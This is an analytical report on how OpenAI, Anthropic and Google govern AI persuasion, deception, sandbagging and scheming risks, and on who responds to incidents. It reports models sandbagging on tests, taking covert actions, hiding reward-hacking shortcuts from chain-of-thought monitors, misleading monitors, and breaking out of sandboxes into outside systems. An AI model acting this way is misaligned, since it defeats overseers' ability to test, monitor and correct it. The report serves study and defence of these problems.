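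*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, results like these would put the best models above Medium. It is unclear whether any would be High, because persuading paid participants one at a time is different from changing opinion across a country. Under the old rules, OpenAI would have had to resolve this before release.

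There are good reasons to doubt that this ability has much effect on politics yet. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks meaningful influence may be harder to achieve outside experiments.

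The best evidence comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, they gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

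Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because people can choose not to have an openly persuasive conversation with one. Their conclusion supports OpenAI's decision to treat political persuasion as less urgent than hacking.

This evidence is less reassuring about overseers. A voter can avoid talking to a chatbot about economic policy, but a safety researcher may have to read a model's long explanation of its own behaviour before deciding what to do. That is closer to the open conversation than to the secret one. The persuasive effect also has to last only until the researcher decides, so its fading within months matters little. However, none of these experiments tested trained overseers, who might be harder to persuade than survey participants.

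### When nobody tells the model to manipulate

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the model to persuade and measure how well it does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also measures the methods a model chooses for itself. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence they can judge, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason.

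Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement under one of three conditions.

| Condition | What participants saw | Model responses with a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | A model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics | 30.3% |
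| Not told to manipulate | A model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent facts | 8.8% |
| No AI | Cards with one-sided arguments | Not applicable |

The researchers used another AI model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used it only on the policy conversations, because they had checked its accuracy only on those.

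To measure how effective the model was, they recorded whether people changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or risking bonus money on an investment. The results depended on the subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them.
- On investments, both again beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.
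- On supplements, only the version told to manipulate was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences.

Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably lead to more persuasion, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Testers therefore need to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often it changes people's minds.

The 8.8% figure is the most useful one here for judging the risk from misalignment, because the model chose the tactics itself. An honest shopkeeper could similarly ask a model to sell supplements and find that it frightened customers into buying them. The figure is not a pure measure of propensity, however, because the researchers gave the model a side to argue and a reason to hide its goal. The study does not show how often a model would try to influence people without being given such a goal.

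King nonetheless presents the work as a simulation of misuse. Google bases its harmful manipulation tests for models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. It also gives Google a way to measure a model's propensity to manipulate, although Google's misuse rules do not mention propensity.

### Flattery, engagement and overseers

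A model can influence people harmfully without having a political goal. Shah and colleagues count flattery as misalignment when a model learns it because human raters rewarded it in training. A flattering model changes people's behaviour by strengthening what they already want to believe, for example by agreeing with a patient who hopes it is safe to stop taking a medicine.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that four open models increasingly adopted the user's position as a debate went on, a pattern that resembles flattery. The rate rose from 48.2% in the first turn to 81.9% in the fifth with left-wing users, and from 8.8% to 18.6% with radical-right users. Flattery alone would not explain the gap between the two groups, so the models' own political leanings may also have contributed.

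A model trained to keep people engaged might learn to make users feel guilty about ending a conversation, or to encourage a conspiracy theory because the user keeps coming back to discuss it. If the developer wanted longer conversations but not these methods, the behavior would be misalignment. If the developer knew about the methods and approved of them, the behavior would fall outside DeepMind's definitions of both misuse and misalignment, as would a laboratory's own attack on a rival.

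Advertising raises the same difficulty. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book using a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. If a company did this with a real chatbot, the company would be trying to persuade the user, so an investigation limited to malicious users would miss it.

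The most serious possibility is that a model persuades the people who are supposed to control it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned goals could influence the judgement of their human auditors. Tadepalli argues that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world by itself.

Suppose a monitor reports that a model has copied files it did not need, and a researcher asks the model why. Within seconds, the model gives dozens of plausible reasons to think the alert is false. The model would only have to convince the researcher within OpenAI's 30-minute limit for severe alerts. It would have the same advantage it had over the debaters, because it could make claims faster than the researcher could check them.

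Replacing the researcher with another AI might not help, because Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning led an AI monitor to treat a real attack as permitted.

### Safeguards for each kind of persuasion

Refusal training can work well against people who ask for manipulative content. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told several models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise or lower belief in the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Refusal training does not address a model that starts manipulating people unprompted, because there is no request to refuse.

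Accuracy is a more general safeguard. When Costello and colleagues told models to provide only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Training a model to be accurate could restrain it whether or not a person wanted the manipulation. But the model could still be selective about which true facts it mentions. In the Google study, the model instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts still changed people's beliefs about policy and investments.

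| Safeguard | Against an influence campaign | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying | Give the developer grounds to ban customers | No effect |
| Investigations of accounts after release | Can reveal many accounts working together | Little effect, because there may be no guilty customer and the model may act before release |
| Refusal training | Blocks many harmful requests | No effect if nobody makes a request |
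| Records of where content came from | Help people identify AI-made posts and images | Little effect on overseers, who already know they are dealing with an AI |
| Training for accuracy | Makes false claims less likely | Makes false claims less likely, but allows one-sided arguments |
| Tests of how often a model manipulates without instructions to do so | Little direct effect | Can reveal the problem before release |
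| Checks of an overseer's decision against independent evidence | No effect | Make it harder for the model to win by argument alone |

OpenAI named three measures when it dropped persuasion from its framework. Only one, the Model Spec, sets out how the model should behave, while the other two apply to customers. Tests for flattery and manipulation already exist. Akbulut and colleagues point to DarkBench, a benchmark that covers flattery and tactics for keeping users engaged. A developer that relied mainly on monitoring after release could use such tests to look for problems that its investigators would probably miss.

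Protecting overseers calls for different measures. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the length and speed of a model's answers would help, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as trained champion debaters. Important decisions would be safer if they were based on logs and test results and checked by a second reviewer who has not talked to the model.

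## Deception: fraud by users and dishonesty by models

Companies use the word "deception" for at least three problems. A user can have a model write lies to deceive someone else, as in a scam. A model can lie to its user, for instance by claiming it ran a test that it skipped. A model can also deceive its developer, by hiding what it has done or deliberately doing badly on a test. A reviewer can guard against a model's lies by checking its explanation against the logs.

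Deception is misuse when a user commits fraud with a model's help, and misalignment when the model itself lies to users or developers, provided it had the information that it was misleading them. A model's good record on fraud is weak evidence of its honesty, because a model that refuses every scam may still lie to its users about its own work, and one that writes a scam on request may be completely honest with the scammer.

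| Who deceives whom | Where companies deal with it | What tests measure | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user deceives other people with the model's help | Usage policies and threat reports | How often the model complies when told to deceive someone | Refusal training, filters and bans |
| The model deceives its user | Mostly the safety reports that accompany new models | How often the model says something it has reason to think is false | Training for honesty |
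| The model deceives its developer | OpenAI's research categories and loss-of-control tiers, and Google's stealth level | Whether the model can get past oversight, and how often it tries | Better tests, monitoring, and safeguards that hold even if the model is dishonest |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) treats scams as abuse by malicious people, whom the company tries to detect and ban. Anthropic does much the same. Its September 2026 report on misuse lists scams and fraud as one of seven areas of harm, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

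Responsibility for preventing deception is least settled when a model lies to its own user. A single lie of this kind is rarely severe enough to count towards a capability threshold, and banning the user is no remedy because the user is not at fault. OpenAI's framework mentions honesty towards users only as possible evidence that a model follows instructions.

### A dating scam with hundreds of victims a month

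OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam that found victims through social media advertisements. The operators were based in Cambodia and ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. They kept conversations going with both manual prompts and automated chatbots. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) adds that they used ChatGPT to write the advertisements and pressed targets to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and removed the accounts.

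The misuse label fits well here. ChatGPT did what its users wanted, so training it to be more honest with them would have changed nothing. The danger came entirely from external deployment, and the investigators who look for criminal customers were the right people to deal with it. The automated chatbots are a partial exception because they talk to victims directly, so training the model not to deceive anyone in the conversation could also help.

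Refusal training is hard to apply to fraud because much of a scammer's work looks ordinary. OpenAI banned a network of accounts that was probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have linked to scam compounds. The network created fake personas and translated messages to its targets, and some users also had ChatGPT draft internal announcements. A single request to translate a friendly message doesn't reveal a scam, so investigators have to look at whole accounts, as they do with influence operations.

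In *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, Bîzgă (2026) reports that OpenAI also found signs of human trafficking and forced criminality inside some of the compounds. Some of the people writing the prompts may therefore have been victims themselves. Banning their accounts still protects the scams' targets, but it will not deter people who are forced to run the scams.

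Blocking every conversation about scams would not work. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. If that is right, blocking these conversations could affect more people trying to protect themselves than criminals.

### Telling a lie from an error

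Some developers already test for fraud and dishonesty separately. xAI's safety report, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), has one section each on "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" and capabilities with both good and bad uses.

Testers measure how useful a model is to a scammer by asking it to deceive somebody and counting how often it complies. They may also use jailbreaks, as a criminal would. Scoring is fairly easy because the right answer is to refuse.

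Honesty is harder to score, because a false statement may be an ordinary error. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false and intends people to believe it. xAI measures this with a modified version of MASK, a set of questions that tests whether models report their beliefs faithfully. Evaluators first ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask it again in a situation that pressures it to say something else. A model that wrongly believes a company made a profit, and says so both times, is mistaken but honest, but it is lying if it changes its answer under pressure.

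MASK uses prompts that pressure the model to lie, so a high score for lying may partly show that the model does what its user seems to want. To test whether a model deceives people of its own accord, testers need situations where nobody asks for deception but the model could gain from it.

The best-known study of this kind is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI (September 2025). The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not share. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall a set of rules against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. To check that the models had learned more than how to pass their training tasks,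 the researchers ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were unlike those tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before the training | Covert actions after it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction in both models. But the models often wrote in their chain of thought that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that covert actions became rarer when they made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

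This matters much less for fraud. A scammer's request is the same in a test as in real life, so a model that refuses it because it suspects a test will probably refuse real scammers too. But when a model has an opportunity to cheat unnoticed, its behaviour may depend on whether it thinks anyone is watching.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an Alignment Forum post, notes that the researchers had seen recognition both improve and worsen behaviour. Sometimes the model concluded that "this is a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass". Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage, and the commenter reasonably asked how much of the result came from such phrases and how much from misalignment. The post also reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3.1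 than in Gemini 3.0 or 2.5.

Results for newer models are mostly encouraging. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating is not always deceptive, because a model can cheat openly, but a model that cheats less has less cheating to conceal.

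### Thresholds for a model that can hide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers deception of the developer in two of its research categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging. A model is sandbagging if its test results differ so much from its performance in real conditions that the test is no longer valid. These two are the only research categories that OpenAI defines by both the "ability and propensity" of a model. Including propensity makes sense because the test results are still valid if a model could fool its testers but never does.

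The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework grade a model's skill at deception together with its skill at ordinary work.

| Tier | Ordinary work | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but less well than expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
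| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert human on long, complex tasks | Can reliably avoid detection by various kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring of the model and its chain of thought cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

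OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. One problem is that the two skills need not improve together. A model that was mediocre at programming but very good at hiding its mistakes would match the first tier in one column and the second or third in the other. It could be more dangerous than a brilliant programmer that hid nothing, and the framework does not specify which column should determine a model's tier.

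It is also hard to confirm whether a model belongs in the top tier. If monitoring cannot rule out that a model is evading control, a clean record is no evidence that the model belongs in a lower tier. Testers would have to measure the model's skill at concealment directly, by asking it to hide something and seeing whether it succeeds.

Google DeepMind takes this approach in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. The tests measure the two skills behind Google's stealth level, situational awareness and getting around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests very probably cannot scheme successfully in deployment, and they used this argument to make a safety case for the Gemini models current at the time. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require proof that the model has good intentions.

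Once a model reaches Google's stealth level, Google DeepMind can no longer cite the model's inability as evidence of safety. It promises to assess the remaining risk periodically, and may consider the model's propensities as well as its capabilities and the defences around it. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

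### Why a low score needs evidence about alignment

Capability tests are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon but deliberately gives poor answers when tested. Its developer would place it below the threshold for biology and release it without the misuse safeguards that the threshold requires. A terrorist could then ask the same questions and get good answers. The model's dishonesty alone would have made the misuse testing fail.

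Something like this happened in one of the tests that Schoen and colleagues ran. o3 found a document saying that a model that did too well at chemistry would not be deployed, and it reasoned that it should get some of the answers wrong. The result shows that a model from 2025 could connect a test score with a decision about its own release and act on that connection without being told to. It doesn't show that any developer has underestimated a model in practice, because the researchers had planted the document.

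Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, affects low scores much more than high ones. A working exploit is good evidence of a model's ability whatever its motives, but testers learn something from a failed attempt only if the model was trying. OpenAI's governance framework treats a measured capability as a lower bound because better tools may later get more out of the model, and that remains correct if the model is sandbagging. But the framework also relies on some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and sandbagging makes those tests less reliable for that purpose.

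The Preparedness Framework suggests two remedies for sandbagging. Testers can find a test method that overcomes it, or they can assume a cautious upper bound based on results where the model was not sandbagging. For the first, they might train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than the extra practice should explain. The second works only if they have some results they can trust to be free of sandbagging. Either way, they first need a reason to suspect the model, which an ordinary capability test won't give them.

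Developers can also make sandbagging pointless by applying safeguards regardless of test results. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it was, so the model would have gained little by deliberately doing poorly on tests. Threat reports are another check because they document what criminals have done with a model outside tests. But they arrive only after release, which is too late to guard against biological weapons.

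Misuse testing therefore depends on evidence about alignment mainly when the result is reassuring and the developer plans to leave out a safeguard because of it. Google appears to accept some of this. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The parts on cybersecurity and harmful manipulation have no section with that title, although a low score could mislead testers there too.

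Google's argument from inability has the same weakness. A model might fail the stealth tests because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and is using it to fail on purpose. But hiding an ability well requires some of the skills the tests measure, so a model that has always been poor at working out its situation is unlikely to know which test to fail. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for weaker models, but less so for models near the threshold, where Google needs it most.

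### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

When a model writes scam messages, its developer can penalise the messages in training. If the model stops writing them, it has stopped helping the scammer. Dishonesty is harder to train away because what the developer can see may be only a sign of the problem, and training can remove that sign without fixing the problem.

Google found an example in one of its training runs, a small one that did not contribute to any model it released. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's report on Argon in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong.

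| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking the reward in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with such hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in suspicious features means it took 126 at the end. The shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, about four times as many.

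The penalty seems to have caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them at roughly the same rate throughout. Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, or that penalties always fail against dishonesty. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since training may have just made certain words less likely. But a monitor loses its warning in either case. Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning similarly misled a monitor without any clear sign that the model meant to mislead it. The model in the small run still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so monitoring its reasoning would have remained useful.

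The result matters for Google's plans because Google names chain-of-thought monitoring as the safeguard for models at the stealth level. Penalising a model's reasoning could damage that safeguard before the model reached that level. Some models may also be able to control what their reasoning shows without such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score means that a model can control what its reasoning shows when asked, but is not evidence that it does so in normal use.

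Other developers do penalise dishonesty. xAI has an AI judge rate how severe a model's undesirable behaviour is, and lowers the model's reward to match. It does this in environments designed to provoke the behaviour and, as a general penalty, in several others. Google's experience suggests that what the judge can read matters a great deal. A judge that compares the model's claims with what happened penalises the lie itself, but if it also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning.

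Schoen and colleagues' approach is more promising because they gave the model reasons not to act covertly during training and tested the result on unfamiliar tasks. Even so, they could not fully separate honesty from skill at recognising tests. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The team includes researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI. If their method works on the largest models, a developer could check during training whether a penalty was reducing the cheating or only the model's tendency to mention it.

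## Which teams and officers are responsible

Managing a dangerous capability involves testing the model, building safeguards, responding when something goes wrong and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a developer discovers that a penalty has only taught a model to hide its shortcuts, for example, someone needs the authority to change the training, and that person may not be on the team that found the problem. OpenAI has published a lot about who makes the final decisions, but it is harder to find out who has to build and maintain each safeguard, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

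### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, but the chief executive or a designee decides and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying.

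The board is the main check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The advisory group has its own authority to approve the descriptions of how each harm could occur and to decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

The same people make decisions about misuse and misalignment, so nobody has to determine the likely cause of a harm before bringing a decision to them. But they depend on staff reports about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI makes its chief executive responsible for giving this work enough resources but does not name the teams that must do it.

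OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, assigns legal responsibility for complying with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and for complying with the EU code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's directors also oversee severe risks for EU purposes.

The framework lists the officers who may propose changes to it: the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel. The Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership may also propose changes. The legal department manages the process, and major changes go to the board committee and the Irish directors.

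A regulator can tell which company to hold responsible, but not which team at that company has to correct a model that attacks the wrong server. The right to propose a new rule does not make an officer responsible for a safeguard.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

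OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, senior staff lead the work on separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response on August 18.

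Whether anybody looks for harms that fall between the subjects matters more than the team's name. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team had a complete view of the risks any more. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain receives reports on all three subjects. But those subjects are the three capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, which do not include misalignment. The cybersecurity leader may well be responsible for models that hack without being told to, but the spokesperson's statement does not make this clear. It is also unclear from the statement whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness, a post that its governance framework listed in May.

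Research managers also have a role. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the new safety requirements for developing models at a briefing in August. Glaese said the requirements vary with the level of risk. The managers' part in the briefing suggests that the people who run the training also set some of its safety rules. If so, the rules are set by people close to the work, but those people also have a reason to keep the training going.

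OpenAI could settle these questions in its next Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023.

### Who responds to an alert at OpenAI

OpenAI has assigned responsibility most clearly for emergencies. When its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI writes that these teams are "expected to" pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

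That wording is weaker than "must", but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the work to continue. In June, on-call staff had seen agents probing the network and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Paging all three teams means nobody has to classify the problem first. The same incident might look like a compromised package service to a security engineer and like models learning to work together to a safety researcher. But each team might wait for another to act. OpenAI's August description does not specify who decides if the teams disagree.

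OpenAI has since automated that decision for one kind of alert. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the work, according to 日本時事新聞.

The 30 minutes also don't start until an alert is issued. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning, so a model could continue for about an hour even if everyone met their targets. Stopping the model should add only seconds with the central system that OpenAI's *Control Room* describes, so nearly all of the delay would come from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

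### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, came with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. In one case OpenAI has disclosed under its new policy, a model in training got past the access controls on a government statistics site.

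Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI also looks for incidents itself, and investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. This should bring out cases that no law requires it to report. But the advisory group may have recommended releasing the model involved, in which case it would be deciding whether to publish evidence against its own recommendation.

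After the Hugging Face intrusion, the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigators, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations of such incidents as limited and voluntary. It says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow.

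Neither California's rules nor the EU's guaranteed that an outsider would find out which team should have stopped the agents in June. California officials said the intrusion fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

### Anthropic's teams and the engineers it moved

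Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and its Threat Intelligence team investigates criminal customers. Other teams work on safeguards, security and alignment.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on whether a model's test results and safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder, took over as the officer that month. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these duties may have changed.

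In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing an effort across Anthropic to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

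Anthropic made these moves because its Mythos models had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to target, its staff were running more autonomous agents than its older monitoring could handle, and it was adding infrastructure so quickly that its security had to grow too. It described the moves on August 31 in its account of improvements after Claude's intrusions into real systems during tests, but they were not a response to those intrusions, which it discovered only in July.

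The effort therefore addressed threats from both thieves and Anthropic's own models. Some of the resulting measures help against both, such as blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default and giving fewer accounts permanent access to model weights.

However, Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the intrusions happened. Improving Anthropic's own systems could not close an internet connection on a contractor's network, and a security team responsible only for its own company's systems may never look at the contractor's.

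### The warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic had a different problem in training, where it already had people to do the checking. Models practise on tasks in training environments, each of which scores results in its own way. A badly made environment can teach a model to cheat. The staff who own each environment build and repair it, automated monitors flag suspected faults, and human reviewers decide whether the flags are right.

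By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. For about a month starting in April, it froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models. It also rebuilt the review process and asked the environments' owners to test and fix their work. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and required each of those to pass a new review before returning to training.

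Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. It suspects these failures contributed to Claude's intrusions, though it does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

To see how bad the effects could be, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The experiment concentrated the flaws, so it cannot show how much damage a few missed ones would do. But the bioweapons advice is a good reason for misuse teams to care about the quality of training environments, which they might otherwise consider another team's job.

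Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and its alignment-training and reinforcement-learning teams are working together on better environments. In its August account, Anthropic does not identify the reviewers' team or say who can overrule a dismissal. Task owners know most about how their tasks should work, but they have a reason to want those tasks back in training quickly, so someone else should make the final decision.

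### New rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the intrusions. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation:** By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The evaluator verifies this before each evaluation.
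- **A trial escape:** The evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model should stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task:** The evaluator confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
- **Explicit limits:** Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
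- **Live monitoring:** A monitor that knows those limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and the model may then decide that whatever it finds must be simulated.

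These rules make the evaluator responsible for most of the containment, whatever the cause of an attack. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. This division of responsibility is much clearer than before, when Anthropic largely relied on the test environment being set up correctly. But the published rules do not specify who checks that an evaluator has followed them, or what happens if it hasn't.

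Anthropic also follows the practices in its own tests, but it does not name the team that receives alerts from its real-time escape detector.

### Google's unnamed owners

Google DeepMind writes in its Frontier Safety Framework that responsibilities for assessing and reducing risks are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The process includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. The framework does not name a team, officer or committee for any safeguard. "The appropriate governance function" approves deployments for both misuse and misalignment risks, so it is unclear whether one body handles both.

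Google may well have assigned responsibility for every safeguard internally. After Gemini broke into three companies during tests, Google's vice president of security engineering spoke for the company, which suggests that security staff had a large part in the response but does not show who was responsible for finding out why the model guessed passwords.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
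| Testing what models can do | Research leaders for three capabilities, under the head of safety | Frontier Red Team and outside evaluators | Not named in the framework |
| Building safeguards | Not named in either framework | Safeguards, security and alignment teams, and the owners of training environments | Not named in the framework |
| Responding to incidents | Safety, security and research teams for the most severe alerts | Threat Intelligence for criminal customers; not named for attempted escapes | Not named in the framework |
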